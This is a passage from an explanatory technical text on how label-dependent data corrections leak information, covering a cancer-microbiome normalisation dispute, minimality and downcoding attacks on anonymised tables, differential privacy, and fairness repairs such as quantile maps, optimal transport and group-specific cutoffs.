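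Austin and Korem then applied the log-ratio to the four cancer examples. In three of them, the transformed values differed significantly between the groups. The lung cancer example supports their argument only weakly, because the bacterium's raw shares already differed between the groups. They could not reproduce the fourth example, Mulikevirus. They state that their work does not validate the original normalisation or its findings, and that they have not shown that there was no leak.

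In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) defends the 2023 reanalysis. He accepts their theoretical argument but calls it a straw man, because his group had documented two major errors and had never claimed that empty columns becoming predictive was enough to invalidate the study. He also challenges them to replicate the link between kidney cancer and *Thiorhodospira*, a bacterium that he says lives only in a Siberian soda lake.

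The challenge misses Austin and Korem's point, since they had warned against giving these columns any biological meaning. The straw man charge is only partly fair. The reanalysis did describe two errors, but it also said that either was enough to invalidate the study. It inferred the second error from the predictive power of columns that had started as zeros, and Austin and Korem show that this inference is not valid on its own.

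### Telling the two explanations apart

The strongest evidence for injected information is the repeated value in 71 adrenal tumours. A log-ratio depends on the sample's geometric mean, which would have to be virtually identical in all 71 tumours to produce the same value to nine decimal places. Austin and Korem reproduced an association with adrenal cancer, but they do not report reproducing the repeated value. In a dataset this large, a difference can be highly significant but of little use for classifying individual tumours.

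The repetition is not conclusive, because Poore and colleagues had applied quantile normalisation to this version of the data. This step gives every sample the same distribution of values, which can create ties between samples without using any labels. But it does not obviously explain why most adrenal tumours share a value that so few other samples have.

A more direct test would be to train classifiers on the 66 empty genera after Voom and again after SNM. Voom's output does not depend on the batch labels, so any accuracy before SNM must come from the samples themselves. If accuracy rose sharply after SNM, the batch labels would be the likely source, although removing noise can also uncover a real signal. Neither side appears to have published this comparison.

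Austin and Korem recommend shuffling the classifier's target labels before running the normalisation. If a classifier still beats chance, the pipeline has leaked label information. This is a good test for the tumour-versus-normal classifiers, because SNM used sample type. It would not work for cancer type, which SNM never used. Shuffling the cancer types would leave the normalised data unchanged and break the link between cancer type and hospital, so accuracy would fall to chance whether or not the correction had encoded the hospital in the data. The permuted labels that Sepich-Poore and colleagues used as a control have the same limitation.

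Even if the information did come from the samples, it may not reflect the biology of cancer. A sample's total number of reads and apparent diversity can depend on where it was sequenced, in which case the empty columns would contain residual information about the batch. Austin and Korem also recommend testing classifiers on batches that were not used in training, which would help expose both residual and injected batch information. This test is not possible within TCGA for cancer types that came from a single centre.

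### Reanalyses since 2025

The blog post on supervised normalisation had applied stricter corrections to 1,809 of the cancer samples and reported that a classifier could no longer identify cancer types. But its code appears to put the predictions and the true cancer types in different orders before comparing them, which would produce chance accuracy whatever the classifier had learned.

In September 2025, Salzberg's group published a much larger reanalysis, of whole-genome sequences from 5,734 samples covering 25 cancer types. The group found few links between cancer and microbes, according to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*. This finding makes the original biological claim less plausible, but it does not show how the normalisation produced its values.

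Researchers still use the method. *PTTM*, a database of tumour microbes published in 2025, applies Voom and SNM to data from 78 sequencing centres and preserves the difference between tumours and adjacent normal tissue. A classifier trained on its normalised values to separate tumours from normal tissue would again be predicting a label that the correction had used.

The clearest recent comparison of corrections with and without the label concerns Alzheimer's disease. *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer's disease classifiers*, published in October 2026, combines gut microbe data from four groups of people and tests classifiers on whichever group was left out of training. When the researchers gave everyone's diagnosis to ComBat-seq, a version of ComBat for sequencing counts, the average AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.493, slightly worse than guessing. Without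 the diagnosis, the same correction barely changed the AUC.

Using the label therefore lowered the scores here, whereas in the confound regression experiments it often raised them. In one of the four groups the AUC was 0.308, far below chance. The correction may have shifted the groups differently, so that a pattern learned from three of them was reversed in the fourth. The researchers did not test what caused the drop.

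## Anonymised tables and the minimality attack

Hospitals and statistical offices sometimes publish tables with one row per person and the names removed. The protected attribute in such a table is a sensitive value, such as a diagnosis. Researchers need the diagnoses, so the publisher keeps them and usually makes the other columns vaguer to stop anyone from matching diagnoses to people. Some algorithms use the diagnoses to decide which rows to make vaguer. An adversary who knows this can sometimes infer diagnoses from which rows were made vaguer.

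### Quasi-identifiers, k-anonymity and l-diversity

Deleting names is not enough to anonymise a table, because a combination of ordinary facts can identify a person. A quasi-identifier is a set of columns, such as postcode, birth date and sex, that an adversary may be able to look up elsewhere. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) cites research in which those three facts were enough to identify 87% of the US population.

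A table is k-anonymous if at least k records share each combination of quasi-identifier values that appears in it. Publishers usually achieve this by coarsening the values, for example by replacing a birth date with a birth month. An adversary who knows a person's exact details then finds at least k matching rows and has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right one.

But if everyone in the matching group has HIV, the adversary learns the person's diagnosis without having to pick the right row. A stricter rule, l-diversity, addresses this. In its simplest form, it allows no sensitive value to make up more than 1/l of any group of records with the same quasi-identifiers. With l = 2, an adversary who knows which group a person belongs to should never be more than 50% sure of that person's diagnosis.

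An algorithm can make a table k-anonymous by reading only the quasi-identifiers, so k-anonymisation is a label-blind edit with respect to the diagnoses. To make a table l-diverse, the algorithm must also read the diagnoses. Because coarser data are less useful, it coarsens only when a group breaks the l-diversity rule, which happens only when the group's sensitive values are too uniform. The coarsening is therefore evidence about those values. In *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing*, Wong, Fu and colleagues (2007) showed how an adversary can use this evidence.

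### Two diagnoses among seven people

In their main example, a publisher wants a table of seven people to be 2-diverse.

| Person | Birth month | Diagnosis | Published birth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andre | November 1930 | HIV | November or December 1930 |
| Kim | November 1930 | HIV | November or December 1930 |
| Jeremy | December 1930 | Not sensitive | November or December 1930 |
| Victoria | December 1930 | Not sensitive | November or December 1930 |
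| Ellen | December 1930 | Not sensitive | November or December 1930 |
| Sally | December 1930 | Not sensitive | November or December 1930 |
| Ben | December 1930 | Not sensitive | November or December 1930 |

Everyone in the November group has HIV, which breaks the 50% rule, so the publisher merges the two months. The published table contains only the last two columns. Two of the seven identical-looking rows (29%) now list HIV, so the table satisfies the rule.

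Suppose an adversary knows who is in the table and when they were born. The adversary also knows that the publisher was aiming for 2-diversity and coarsens only when necessary. They can reason as follows:

1. The table contains two HIV diagnoses.
2. Two of the seven people were born in November and five in December.
3. The December group cannot have broken the rule. Even if both diagnoses belonged to people in that group, they would make up only 40% of it.
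4. The publisher merged the months, so some group must have broken the rule. It can only have been November.
5. One diagnosis in a group of two is exactly 50%, which the rule allows. The November group therefore broke the rule only if both of its members have HIV.
6. Andre and Kim both have HIV.

There are 21 ways to assign two HIV diagnoses to seven people, and only one would have made the publisher merge the months. The adversary's confidence that Andre has one of the diagnoses therefore rises from 29% to 100%.

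The published table reveals no more than the original, which listed both HIV diagnoses next to November. But the edit restored the link it had removed, in another form. The exact birth months alone give no clue to who has HIV, whereas merging them added information to the quasi-identifiers by showing that one group had too many cases. A reader could then recover the link using the number of HIV diagnoses in the other column.

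The same reasoning would still expose Andre and Kim if the publisher merged the two November rows with only two of the December rows, so that HIV accounted for exactly half of the merged group.

The adversary does not need every name either. Andre's birth month and the number of people born in each month are enough. A longer version of the work, *Anonymization-Based Attacks in Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2009), notes that such information can be cheap, citing a researcher who bought a city's voter list for 20 dollars and used it to identify people in medical records.

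### Inferences short of certainty

An adversary is often left with several possibilities. Wong and colleagues describe a merged group of 14 people, five of whom have HIV. It combines two original groups of two people each with one of ten. The group of ten cannot have broken the 50% rule, since even five cases would be exactly half of it, so both people in at least one of the pairs must have HIV. Of the 2,002 ways to assign the five diagnoses, 430 meet this condition. A given person in either pair has HIV in 62% of those 430, compared with the 36% chance estimated from the merged group alone.

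An attacker who knows more about the algorithm can learn more from the table. The 2009 paper discusses Incognito, an algorithm that chooses, among the tables that satisfy the rule, the one that loses the least information. Suppose one man and four women have two HIV diagnoses between them. Incognito publishes a table that hides everyone's sex but shows whether each person is an undergraduate or a postgraduate. A table that showed sex and hid level of study would have lost less information, so it must have broken the rule. The women cannot have caused this, because even two cases among four is exactly 50%, which the rule allows, so the man must have HIV.

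### The test on census data

Wong and colleagues tried the attack on Adult, a set of census records that is a common benchmark. After they removed incomplete records, 45,222 people remained. They used eight columns, including age, occupation and native country, as the quasi-identifier. The sensitive value was schooling that ended before ninth grade, which applied to 1,566 people.

They made the table 2-diverse with an existing algorithm and calculated how confident an adversary could be about each person. That confidence was supposed to be at most 0.5, but it averaged about 0.9 across the records that exceeded this limit.

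One exposed record belonged to a self-employed 80-year-old who had left school after seventh or eighth grade. Two other 80-year-olds of the same marital status worked for private employers and had finished high school. The algorithm changed the type of work for the self-employed person and one of the others to "with-pay". If the limited schooling had belonged to one of the two private employees, it would have made up half of their group and the algorithm would have changed nothing. The adversary can therefore be certain that the self-employed person had the limited schooling.

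The average of 0.9 covers only records that had already passed 0.5, which were at most about 12% of the sensitive records when l = 2. The share of exposed records grew as Wong and colleagues added columns to the quasi-identifier, because people then fall into smaller groups that break the rule more easily. It also grew with l, so a stricter guarantee failed for more people. The calculation took about three minutes on an ordinary computer of the time.

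### Why more coarsening does not help

Coarsening the table further, the natural response to a failed privacy test, does not help here. If the publisher replaced "November or December 1930" with "1930", the adversary would still know everyone's exact birth month and that the publisher had to act.

A stricter rule than necessary can also fail. Suppose a publisher wants to keep the adversary's confidence below 50% and, to be safe, makes the table 3-diverse. Two of nine people have HIV, and the original groups contain three people and six. Two cases in the group of six would be exactly one third, which 3-diversity allows, so only the group of three can have broken the rule. Both people with HIV must therefore be in that group, so each of its members has a 67% chance of having HIV.

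Wong and colleagues' own remedy, called MASK, separates the coarsening from the diagnoses. It has three main steps:

1. Make the table k-anonymous using only the quasi-identifiers. This coarsens many groups that would have satisfied l-diversity anyway, so the coarsening no longer indicates anything about the diagnoses.
2. Find the groups that still break the l-diversity rule. For each of them, select l − 1 groups that satisfy it, choosing those with the highest shares of sensitive values.
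3. Give each rule-breaking group a share drawn at random from the selected groups, and change enough of its diagnoses to match.

The random draw hides which groups MASK has altered. If MASK lowered every offending group to the maximum permitted share, an unusual number of groups would have exactly that share, and the adversary would know which groups to suspect.

In the 2009 paper's example, the first step groups a table of six people into three pairs, in which two, one and none of the members have HIV. The first pair breaks the 50% rule, so MASK changes one of its diagnoses to match the second pair. The drawback of this method is that the published table contains a false diagnosis. In the Adult experiments, where the sensitive value was limited schooling, MASK changed few people's education levels, and the quasi-identifiers sometimes lost less detail than under the ordinary l-diversity algorithm.

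### Adversaries who know the whole algorithm

MASK protects against an adversary who knows only that an algorithm coarsens no more than it has to. In *Transparent Anonymization*, Xiao, Tao and Koudas (2010) argue that publishers should assume the adversary knows everything about the algorithm, as cryptographers do. Such an adversary can list every possible original table, run the algorithm on each, and keep only those that produce the published table. The adversary's confidence that Andre has HIV is the share of the remaining tables in which he does.

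In an example from the paper, an algorithm divides eight patients into 2-diverse groups of two, two and four. It chooses the division with the smallest sum of squared group sizes, here 24. One patient, Ed, is in the group of four, whose members all have different diseases. An adversary who knows only that the coarsening is minimal can be 25% sure of Ed's disease.

Anyone who knows the full algorithm can work out Ed's disease. The neighbouring group of two contains one case of gastritis and one of bronchitis. If Ed had any of the other three diseases in his group, the algorithm could have moved him to that neighbouring group. This would have made the group sizes two, three and three, and reduced the sum of squares to 22. The algorithm did not move him, so Ed has gastritis.

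Xiao and colleagues report that a similar attack works against MASK. The six-person table makes this plausible. The published version shows one HIV diagnosis in each of the first two pairs and none in the third. An adversary who knows how MASK works has three possible explanations: MASK changed nothing, it removed a diagnosis from the first pair, or it removed one from the second. If MASK changed the first pair, both its members have HIV. Under the other two explanations, each has a 50% chance of having it. Weighing all three explanations therefore gives each member of the first pair a chance above 50%. The chance is 62.5% if the adversary initially thought each person in the table had a 50% chance of having HIV, and 52.5% if they initially thought it was 10%.

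Xiao and colleagues propose replacing MASK with transparent l-diversity, which requires the adversary's confidence to stay at or below 1/l even if the adversary knows the algorithm, its settings and everyone's quasi-identifiers. An algorithm can meet this standard only if many different assignments of diagnoses could have produced the same published table. This rules out any step that depends entirely on one person's diagnosis, as the decision about Ed did. The paper gives three qualifying algorithms, whose running time grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of records.

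Cormode, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility*, were less worried about the minimality attack because they found that many algorithms are immune to it. For algorithms with a certain symmetry, the adversary's belief rises by at most a small constant. Even for an algorithm they chose because it was especially vulnerable, the belief rises by at most a small constant factor. In their experiments, an adversary's confidence about any individual remained low.

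This is consistent with the 0.9 average on the Adult data because few of those records were exposed. How reassuring a constant factor is also depends on the starting point. Doubling a promised ceiling of 10% still leaves the adversary mostly guessing, but doubling a ceiling of 50% gives certainty.

### Recovering the coarsened columns

Algorithms that form groups using only the quasi-identifiers are immune to the minimality attack. The adversary in these examples already knows everyone's quasi-identifiers, so the choice of groups reveals nothing about the diagnoses. But sometimes the publisher wants to hide the quasi-identifiers themselves, and such an algorithm uses their values to decide how far to coarsen them. In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) shows that an adversary can then undo part of the coarsening, and calls this downcoding.

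Suppose a table records whether four people are old and whether they are rich, and an algorithm makes it 2-anonymous.

| Old | Rich | Published: old | Published: rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | * | * |
| No | No | * | * |
| Yes | No | * | No |
| No | No | * | No |

The six asterisks could stand for 64 combinations of answers. If the first two people had both been old, an algorithm that never coarsens more than it has to would have published "yes" for both, because the table would still have been 2-anonymous. Each pair of asterisks in a column must therefore stand for one "yes" and one "no", which leaves eight combinations. Since the order of the rows means nothing, the only open question is whether the old person in the first pair is also the rich one.

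Larger groups can leak in a similar way. Suppose nine people in a group of ten have typical values in every column and one person is unusual. For each column, the algorithm publishes a narrow range around the typical value if everyone fits within it, and a wide range otherwise. Only the unusual person can fall outside the narrow range, so the pattern of wide and narrow ranges describes that person, even though the grouping was meant to make all ten look the same.

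Cohen proves that for some kinds of clustered data, and a suitable scheme for coarsening them, an adversary can almost always refine at least three eighths of the columns for a fixed fraction of the records. This holds for every algorithm that coarsens minimally within the scheme. With more contrived data, the adversary can refine every column of every record. The attack works even when the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier. Neither MASK nor grouping by quasi-identifiers prevents it, because both were designed to protect a separate sensitive column.

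The proof shows that some datasets are vulnerable, not that typical ones are. It also requires many columns and an adversary who knows the statistical distribution of the data. Cohen did not test downcoding on real anonymisation software, and knew of no free package that guarantees minimal coarsening. The paper does identify three students in a 5-anonymous dataset from the online learning platform EdX, but by matching records with LinkedIn profiles, not by downcoding.

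Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that publishers very rarely use minimal coarsening. The minimum is hard to compute, so practical algorithms use approximations, which they say an adversary cannot reverse. The objection about computation does not apply to Cohen's definition, which requires only that no further local refinement is possible, and this is much easier to achieve than the best possible table. But if publishers seldom use algorithms that meet this definition, Cohen's theorems rarely apply to the tables they release.

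The claim that approximate methods are irreversible is harder to defend. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* (Chhillar, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a method in ARX, a free program popular in medical research. The method searches for the least coarse group of at least k records, sets it aside, and repeats the search on the rest. If it gives a group the age range 1 to 50, the adversary can infer that each half of the range contains at least one member of the group but fewer than k. Otherwise the method would have used only one half. If the ranges of two groups overlap, any records in the overlap must belong to the group that the method formed first.

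Chhillar and colleagues turned such inferences into a system of constraints and counted the original records that could satisfy them. They needed no outside data or knowledge of the distribution. In data from free health clinics and a US hospital database, they found groups for which the attack cut the number of possibilities by average factors of 7 to 39,000. In April 2025 they told ARX's developers about the attack, and the developers added a warning to the documentation in August.

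Even after the largest of these reductions, an adversary may be far from identifying anyone. In the paper's introductory example, four records with three coarsened columns could take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ combinations of values. Dividing that by 39,000 still leaves about 6 × 10¹⁵. The ranges reveal more than they appear to, but the attack alone does not show that patients are at risk.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez accept that the usual definition of k-anonymity permits reversible methods, and would replace it with probabilistic k-anonymity, which states the intended guarantee directly. An adversary who knows the method and has outside data must have at most a 1 in k chance of linking a person to the right record. One way to achieve this is to form groups of at least k similar records and randomly shuffle their quasi-identifiers within each group. The shuffle leaves each column's average and variance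 unchanged.

### Differential privacy

A table can satisfy k-anonymity or l-diversity however the publisher produced it. *Flaws of syntactic privacy definitions* points out the weakness of any such rule: an algorithm can satisfy it every time and still leak private data through its choice of output. Differential privacy instead places the condition on the algorithm. An algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

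Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) ∈ S)

One person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The algorithm has to be randomised.

The seven-person table fails this test for every ε. If Kim did not have HIV, the table would contain one HIV diagnosis instead of two, and the publisher would not have merged the months. The published table would then have probability zero, which remains zero when multiplied by e^ε.

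When the condition holds, knowing the algorithm gives the adversary no advantage, because the definition already uses the algorithm's exact probabilities. Suppose an adversary knows everyone's record except Kim's and thinks there is a 50% chance that Kim has HIV. With ε = 0.1, no output can raise that estimate above 52.5%. Further processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the effect of Kim's own record, so someone may still infer things about Kim from patterns in other people's data.

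The loss of accuracy depends on what the publisher releases. With ε = 0.1, a publisher could report how many people in the Adult data had limited schooling by adding random noise that averages about 10 in size, which hardly matters for a count of 1,566. Publishing each person's answer with the same ε loses much more accuracy, because a method that treats "yes" and "no" alike could report the truth only 52.5% of the time.

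Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that differential privacy makes record-level data useless when ε is small and protects very little when ε is large. With ε = 10, for example, the adversary's confidence about Kim could rise from 50% to 99.995%. Cohen suggests differential privacy as an alternative to k-anonymity, but accepts that publishers would have to give up tables in which each row corresponds to a real person.

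## Fairness methods that treat groups differently

Anonymisation is meant to hide an attribute from the readers of a table, whereas fair classification is meant to stop an attribute such as sex or race from influencing decisions about hiring, lending or parole. Deleting the attribute does not prevent that influence, because a model can often predict the attribute from the other features. Some fairness methods therefore change each person's features, or the decision itself, according to the person's group.

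### Giving both groups the same distribution

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that a hiring practice can be illegal if it affects racial groups very differently, even if the employer never explicitly considers race. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates an 80% rule for detecting such "disparate impact", under which a process fails if it selects one group at no more than 80% of the rate of another.

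*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) connects the 80% rule to how well people's group can be predicted from their features. If nobody can predict the group, no decision based on those features can favour one. They measure predictability with the balanced error rate, the average of a predictor's error rates in the two groups, which is 50% for guessing. Suppose a model selects 30% of the disadvantaged group. To fail the 80% rule, it must select at least 37.5% of the other group, and its decisions then predict the group with a balanced error rate of 46.25% or less. If the best possible predictor has a balanced error rate above 46.25%, no model that selects 30% of the disadvantaged group can fail the rule.

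To make the group unpredictable, they replace each value according to its rank within the person's own group. In their invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so they have the same rank. The repair gives both of them 625, which is halfway between their scores. The formula is

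ȳ = F_A⁻¹(F_x(y))

F_x(y) is the share of group x with values up to y, which is y's rank within that group. F_A⁻¹ maps that rank to the median of the groups' values at that rank, which is the midpoint if there are two groups.

The quantile map depends on the label, but with a single continuous feature it leaks nothing, because it matches the groups' whole distributions and not only their averages. In the continuous example, it lowers the information about the group from 0.078 bits to zero, whereas Oracle LEACE raised it to 0.132. The map's average squared change is 0.008, compared with 0.007 for Oracle LEACE.

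Tied values can make the repair add information about the group or fail to remove what was there. In the yes/no example, the feature is 1 for 50% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. Applied literally, the formula leaves every 1 unchanged. But a 0 has rank 0.5 in group 0 and rank 0.4 in group 1, so the formula turns it into 0.5 in group 0 and leaves it at 0 in group 1. Every record that started as a 0 now identifies its group, and the accuracy of the best guess rises from 55% to 75%. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) describes a milder failure, in which all the ones get one value and all the zeros another, so the feature still carries the same information about the group. Which failure occurs depends on how the analyst treats ties.

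Johndrow and Lum solve this by drawing ranks at random. In group 0, each 0 gets a random rank between 0 and 0.5, and each 1 gets a random rank between 0.5 and 1. In group 1, the dividing point is 0.4, so the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Everyone with a rank below 0.45, the overall share of zeros, then gets a 0, and everyone else gets a 1. Both groups end up with 55% ones, so the feature gives no information about the group, but one person in 20 has a false value. A recipient who also has the original column can still identify those people's groups, because only members of group 0 change from 0 to 1 and only members of group 1 change from 1 to 0.

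### Features that look fair one at a time

Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, so they do not correct differences between groups in how features relate to each other. Suppose two yes/no features always agree in group 0 and always differ in group 1, and each is "yes" for half of each group. Neither feature alone carries information about the group, so the repair changes nothing, but the two together identify everyone's group. This is residual information, as in the two-pixel example.

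Repairing each feature separately can also add information about the group. The continuous example shows this if we add a second feature, the distance between x and 0.5. Because x determines this distance, the pair carries only the 0.078 bits that x carries. The distance has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair leaves it unchanged. But the repair of x moves 0.25 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1 to the same value, 0.375. The first record still has a distance of 0.25, and the second a distance of 0. The same thing happens at almost every rank, so the repaired pair reveals the group with certainty, although each repaired feature alone carries zero bits. Real tables often contain columns calculated from other columns, such as totals and ratios.

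The original experiments could not have detected either problem. Feldman and colleagues used three datasets, covering US incomes, German credit and a firefighters' promotion exam, and three types of classifier: logistic regression, linear support vector machines and Gaussian naive Bayes. The first two are linear and the third weighs the evidence from each feature separately, so none of them can detect whether two features agree. On the agree-or-differ data, all three would have a balanced error rate of 50%, and the test would certify the data as fair, even though a two-level decision tree could identify every record's group. The certificate is valid only if the test uses the best possible predictor, which an auditor may not have.

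The repair's effect on accuracy varied widely. On the income data, balanced accuracy fell from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

### Repairing the features together

Johndrow and Lum account for relationships between features by repairing the features one at a time. They repair the first feature as described above, then rank each person's second feature among people in the same group who have the same repaired first feature, and so on for the remaining features. If the ranks are exact, each repaired feature is independent of the group and of the repaired features before it, so no combination of them can reveal the group.

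In the agree-or-differ example, the method leaves the first feature unchanged. Once the group and the first feature are known, the second has only one possible value, so its random rank can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The method in effect replaces the second feature with a new coin toss, which removes the leak and all the other information that feature contained.

With many features, few people share the same combination of values, so Johndrow and Lum estimate the ranks with regression models. The models also help with small groups, for which the observed ranks are unreliable, and with continuous attributes such as parental income. But if a model is wrong, the repaired distributions will still differ between the groups. Johndrow and Lum therefore advise analysts to check each model and not to automate the process.

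A simulation with 10,000 records compared separate and sequential repair on two features whose relationship differed between the groups. One group's predictions still had a much longer upper tail after separate repair, but the two groups' predictions had almost the same distribution after sequential repair.

They also applied the method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, with race as the protected attribute. A random forest predicted whether people would be rearrested within two years from their age, sex, prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges. The repair lowered the forest's AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71 and made the distributions of predicted risk nearly identical across races. The false positive rate fell from 24% to 18% for African Americans, but rose from 13% to 22% for white people and from 12% to 19% for Hispanic people.

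Johndrow and Lum checked for remaining links between pairs of variables and found that most were close to zero. They do not report training a model to predict race from all six repaired features, which would have been a more direct test. By checking pairs, they could have missed a pattern involving race and two features together.

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, repair all the features at once. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another with the smallest possible change. As in QLEACE, both groups move to their barycentre, but this method aims to match the full distributions. Matching each feature separately is not enough, because the lowest possible balanced error rate for predicting the group is

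½(1 − d)

Here d is the total variation distance between the groups' joint distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the agree-or-differ example, d is 1, so the lowest possible error rate is zero.

### Small samples and partial repairs

Groups in real data are rarely the same size. In an example from del Barrio and colleagues, one group has four people and the other has seven, so each person in the smaller group must match parts of two or three people in the larger one. If the repair averages each person's matches, it produces four values for the smaller group and seven for the larger, and the two sets differ.

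They solve this by splitting each person into weighted copies, one for each match. Both groups then consist of the same ten values with the same weights. But the table no longer has one row per person, and the copies could leak the group if a reader can tell which ones belong together. In this example, everyone in the smaller group has two or three copies, while everyone in the larger group has one or two.

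Feldman and colleagues avoid the mismatch by dividing the ranks into only as many bands as the smallest group has members. Everyone in a band gets the same repaired value. This makes exact values less revealing, but if the smallest group has four members, each feature can take at most four values for everyone.

To compare the methods, del Barrio and colleagues trained two models to predict high incomes from five numerical features in the Adult census data, then tested them on 2,500 other people. The ratio below is the share of women the model predicted to have high incomes, divided by the same share for men.

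| Repair | Logistic regression: ratio | Logistic regression: error | Random forest: ratio | Random forest: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 20.6% | 0.48 | 16.8% |
| Each feature separately | 0.94 | 21.3% | 1.09 | 21.5% |
| Joint, with averaging | 0.94 | 21.8% | 1.10 | 22.7% |
| Joint, with weighted copies | 1.00 | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% |

The weighted copies guarantee a ratio of exactly 1 on the repaired sample, because both groups contain the same points. The results for the other two methods are less informative about leaks, because the researchers trained the models on unrepaired records and repaired only the test records. The models therefore could not learn any pattern that the repair injected. A model trained on repaired records might have learned one, as networks did with QLEACE.

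Because full repair can reduce accuracy, Feldman and colleagues also propose moving each value only part of the way to its repaired position. Partial repair can leave group membership perfectly predictable. Suppose one group's values are spread evenly between 10 and 11 and the other's between −11 and −10. If every value moves 95% of the way, the first group lies between 0.025 and 1.025 and the second between −1.025 and −0.025, so a cutoff at zero still identifies everyone's group.

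Del Barrio and colleagues instead fully repair a random share of the records and leave the rest unchanged. If that share is 95%, the total variation distance between the groups' distributions is at most 0.05, and no predictor of the group can have a balanced accuracy above 52.5%. In the Adult data, randomly repairing 30% of the records was enough for logistic regression to meet the 80% rule, with an error rate of 20.7%. When every record was partially repaired instead, each had to move 55% of the way to its fully repaired value, and the error rate was 21.4%.

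Later work has tried to make transport-based repair more practical. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) uses a small research sample to design the repair of a larger archive, and *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) develops a smooth version of the transport map. With either method, the repaired groups match only as well as the estimated maps allow. Errors in the maps can leave information about the protected attribute in the data, and because each group has its own map, they can also add new information about it.

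*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) compares several ways of computing the barycentre on five datasets. The paper repairs either the features alone or the features together with the outcome. Repairing both requires each record's outcome, so this version, like QLEACE, cannot handle new cases. For classification, the paper measures fairness by the ratio of positive predictions in the two groups. A model can score well on this measure even if its input data still reveal the group.

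### Different cutoffs for different groups

An organisation can also leave the features unchanged and adjust a model's output. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) applies the quantile map to predictions, which it assumes have a continuous distribution and therefore no ties. A simpler adjustment is to set a different cutoff for each group.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose such cutoffs for a trained model. Under its "equal opportunity" criterion, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. In calculations using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, a single cutoff for all races gave a lender 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity gave 92.8%, and equal approval rates gave 69.8%. The last two rules require the lender to know each applicant's race when making the decision.

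Suppose the cutoff is 0.60 for group 0 and 0.70 for group 1. An applicant with a score of 0.65 who gets a loan must belong to group 0, and one who does not must belong to group 1. To infer this, an observer must see both the score and the decision and know each group's cutoff. An observer who does not know the cutoffs can estimate them from enough other applicants by finding the range where equal scores lead to different decisions. Someone who knows the group of one applicant in that range can then label everyone else in it.

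If two groups are the same size and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score alone carries no information about a person's group. Any information about the group therefore comes from using different cutoffs. If the cutoffs approve 40% of one group and 30% of the other, the decision alone carries only 0.008 bits. The score and decision together carry 0.1 bits, because they reveal the group of the one person in ten whose score lies between the cutoffs and nothing about anyone else's group.

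The data can reveal an applicant's group even without a column recording the decision. A lender learns who repays only from the loans it grants, so it may train its next model on approved applicants alone. In that dataset, everyone with a score between 0.60 and 0.70 belongs to group 0, so a score in that range reveals the group. The new model could learn to treat this range differently if the groups repay at different rates.

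Random decisions give weaker evidence of an applicant's group. Hardt and colleagues need them to meet a stricter criterion, equalised odds, which also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Each group has two cutoffs, and applicants who score between them are approved at random with a set probability. If applicants with a score of 0.65 have an 80% chance of approval in group 0 and a 40% chance in group 1, an approval raises the probability that the applicant is in group 0 from 50% to 67%.

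Hardt and colleagues note that a lender could calculate the cutoffs with differential privacy. This would protect the people whose records help set the cutoffs, but not a new applicant, because the lender still uses the applicant's group to choose a cutoff.

### Models that rebuild the attribute from proxies

Another approach uses the attribute during training but does not give it to the finished model. This label-blind model cannot add information about a new person's group. It can still treat groups differently by using the information that remains in proxies, which are features correlated with the attribute.

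*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which some function g(x) recovers the protected attribute exactly from the features. The model can then compute the attribute and apply any group-specific rule, including separate cutoffs, making the same decisions as if the attribute were one of its inputs.

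Proxies are usually imperfect, and the model then favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whose chances of being hired had depended only on experience. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tended to have longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

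The researchers found a similar pattern in real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had similar admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. But when the researchers added a fairness constraint, it tended to help applicants whom a separate gender classifier predicted to be female and harm those it predicted to be male. Five of the 43 applicants who lost their place because of the constraint were women.

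Separate cutoffs worked better by the study's own measure. Without a constraint, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The constrained model raised this to 77.6%, and separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy. When accuracy was allowed to fall by up to one more percentage point, separate cutoffs reached about 100%. In four of five public datasets, they also brought the groups' rates closer together than the constrained model did at the same accuracy. In the fifth, both methods came close to equal rates.

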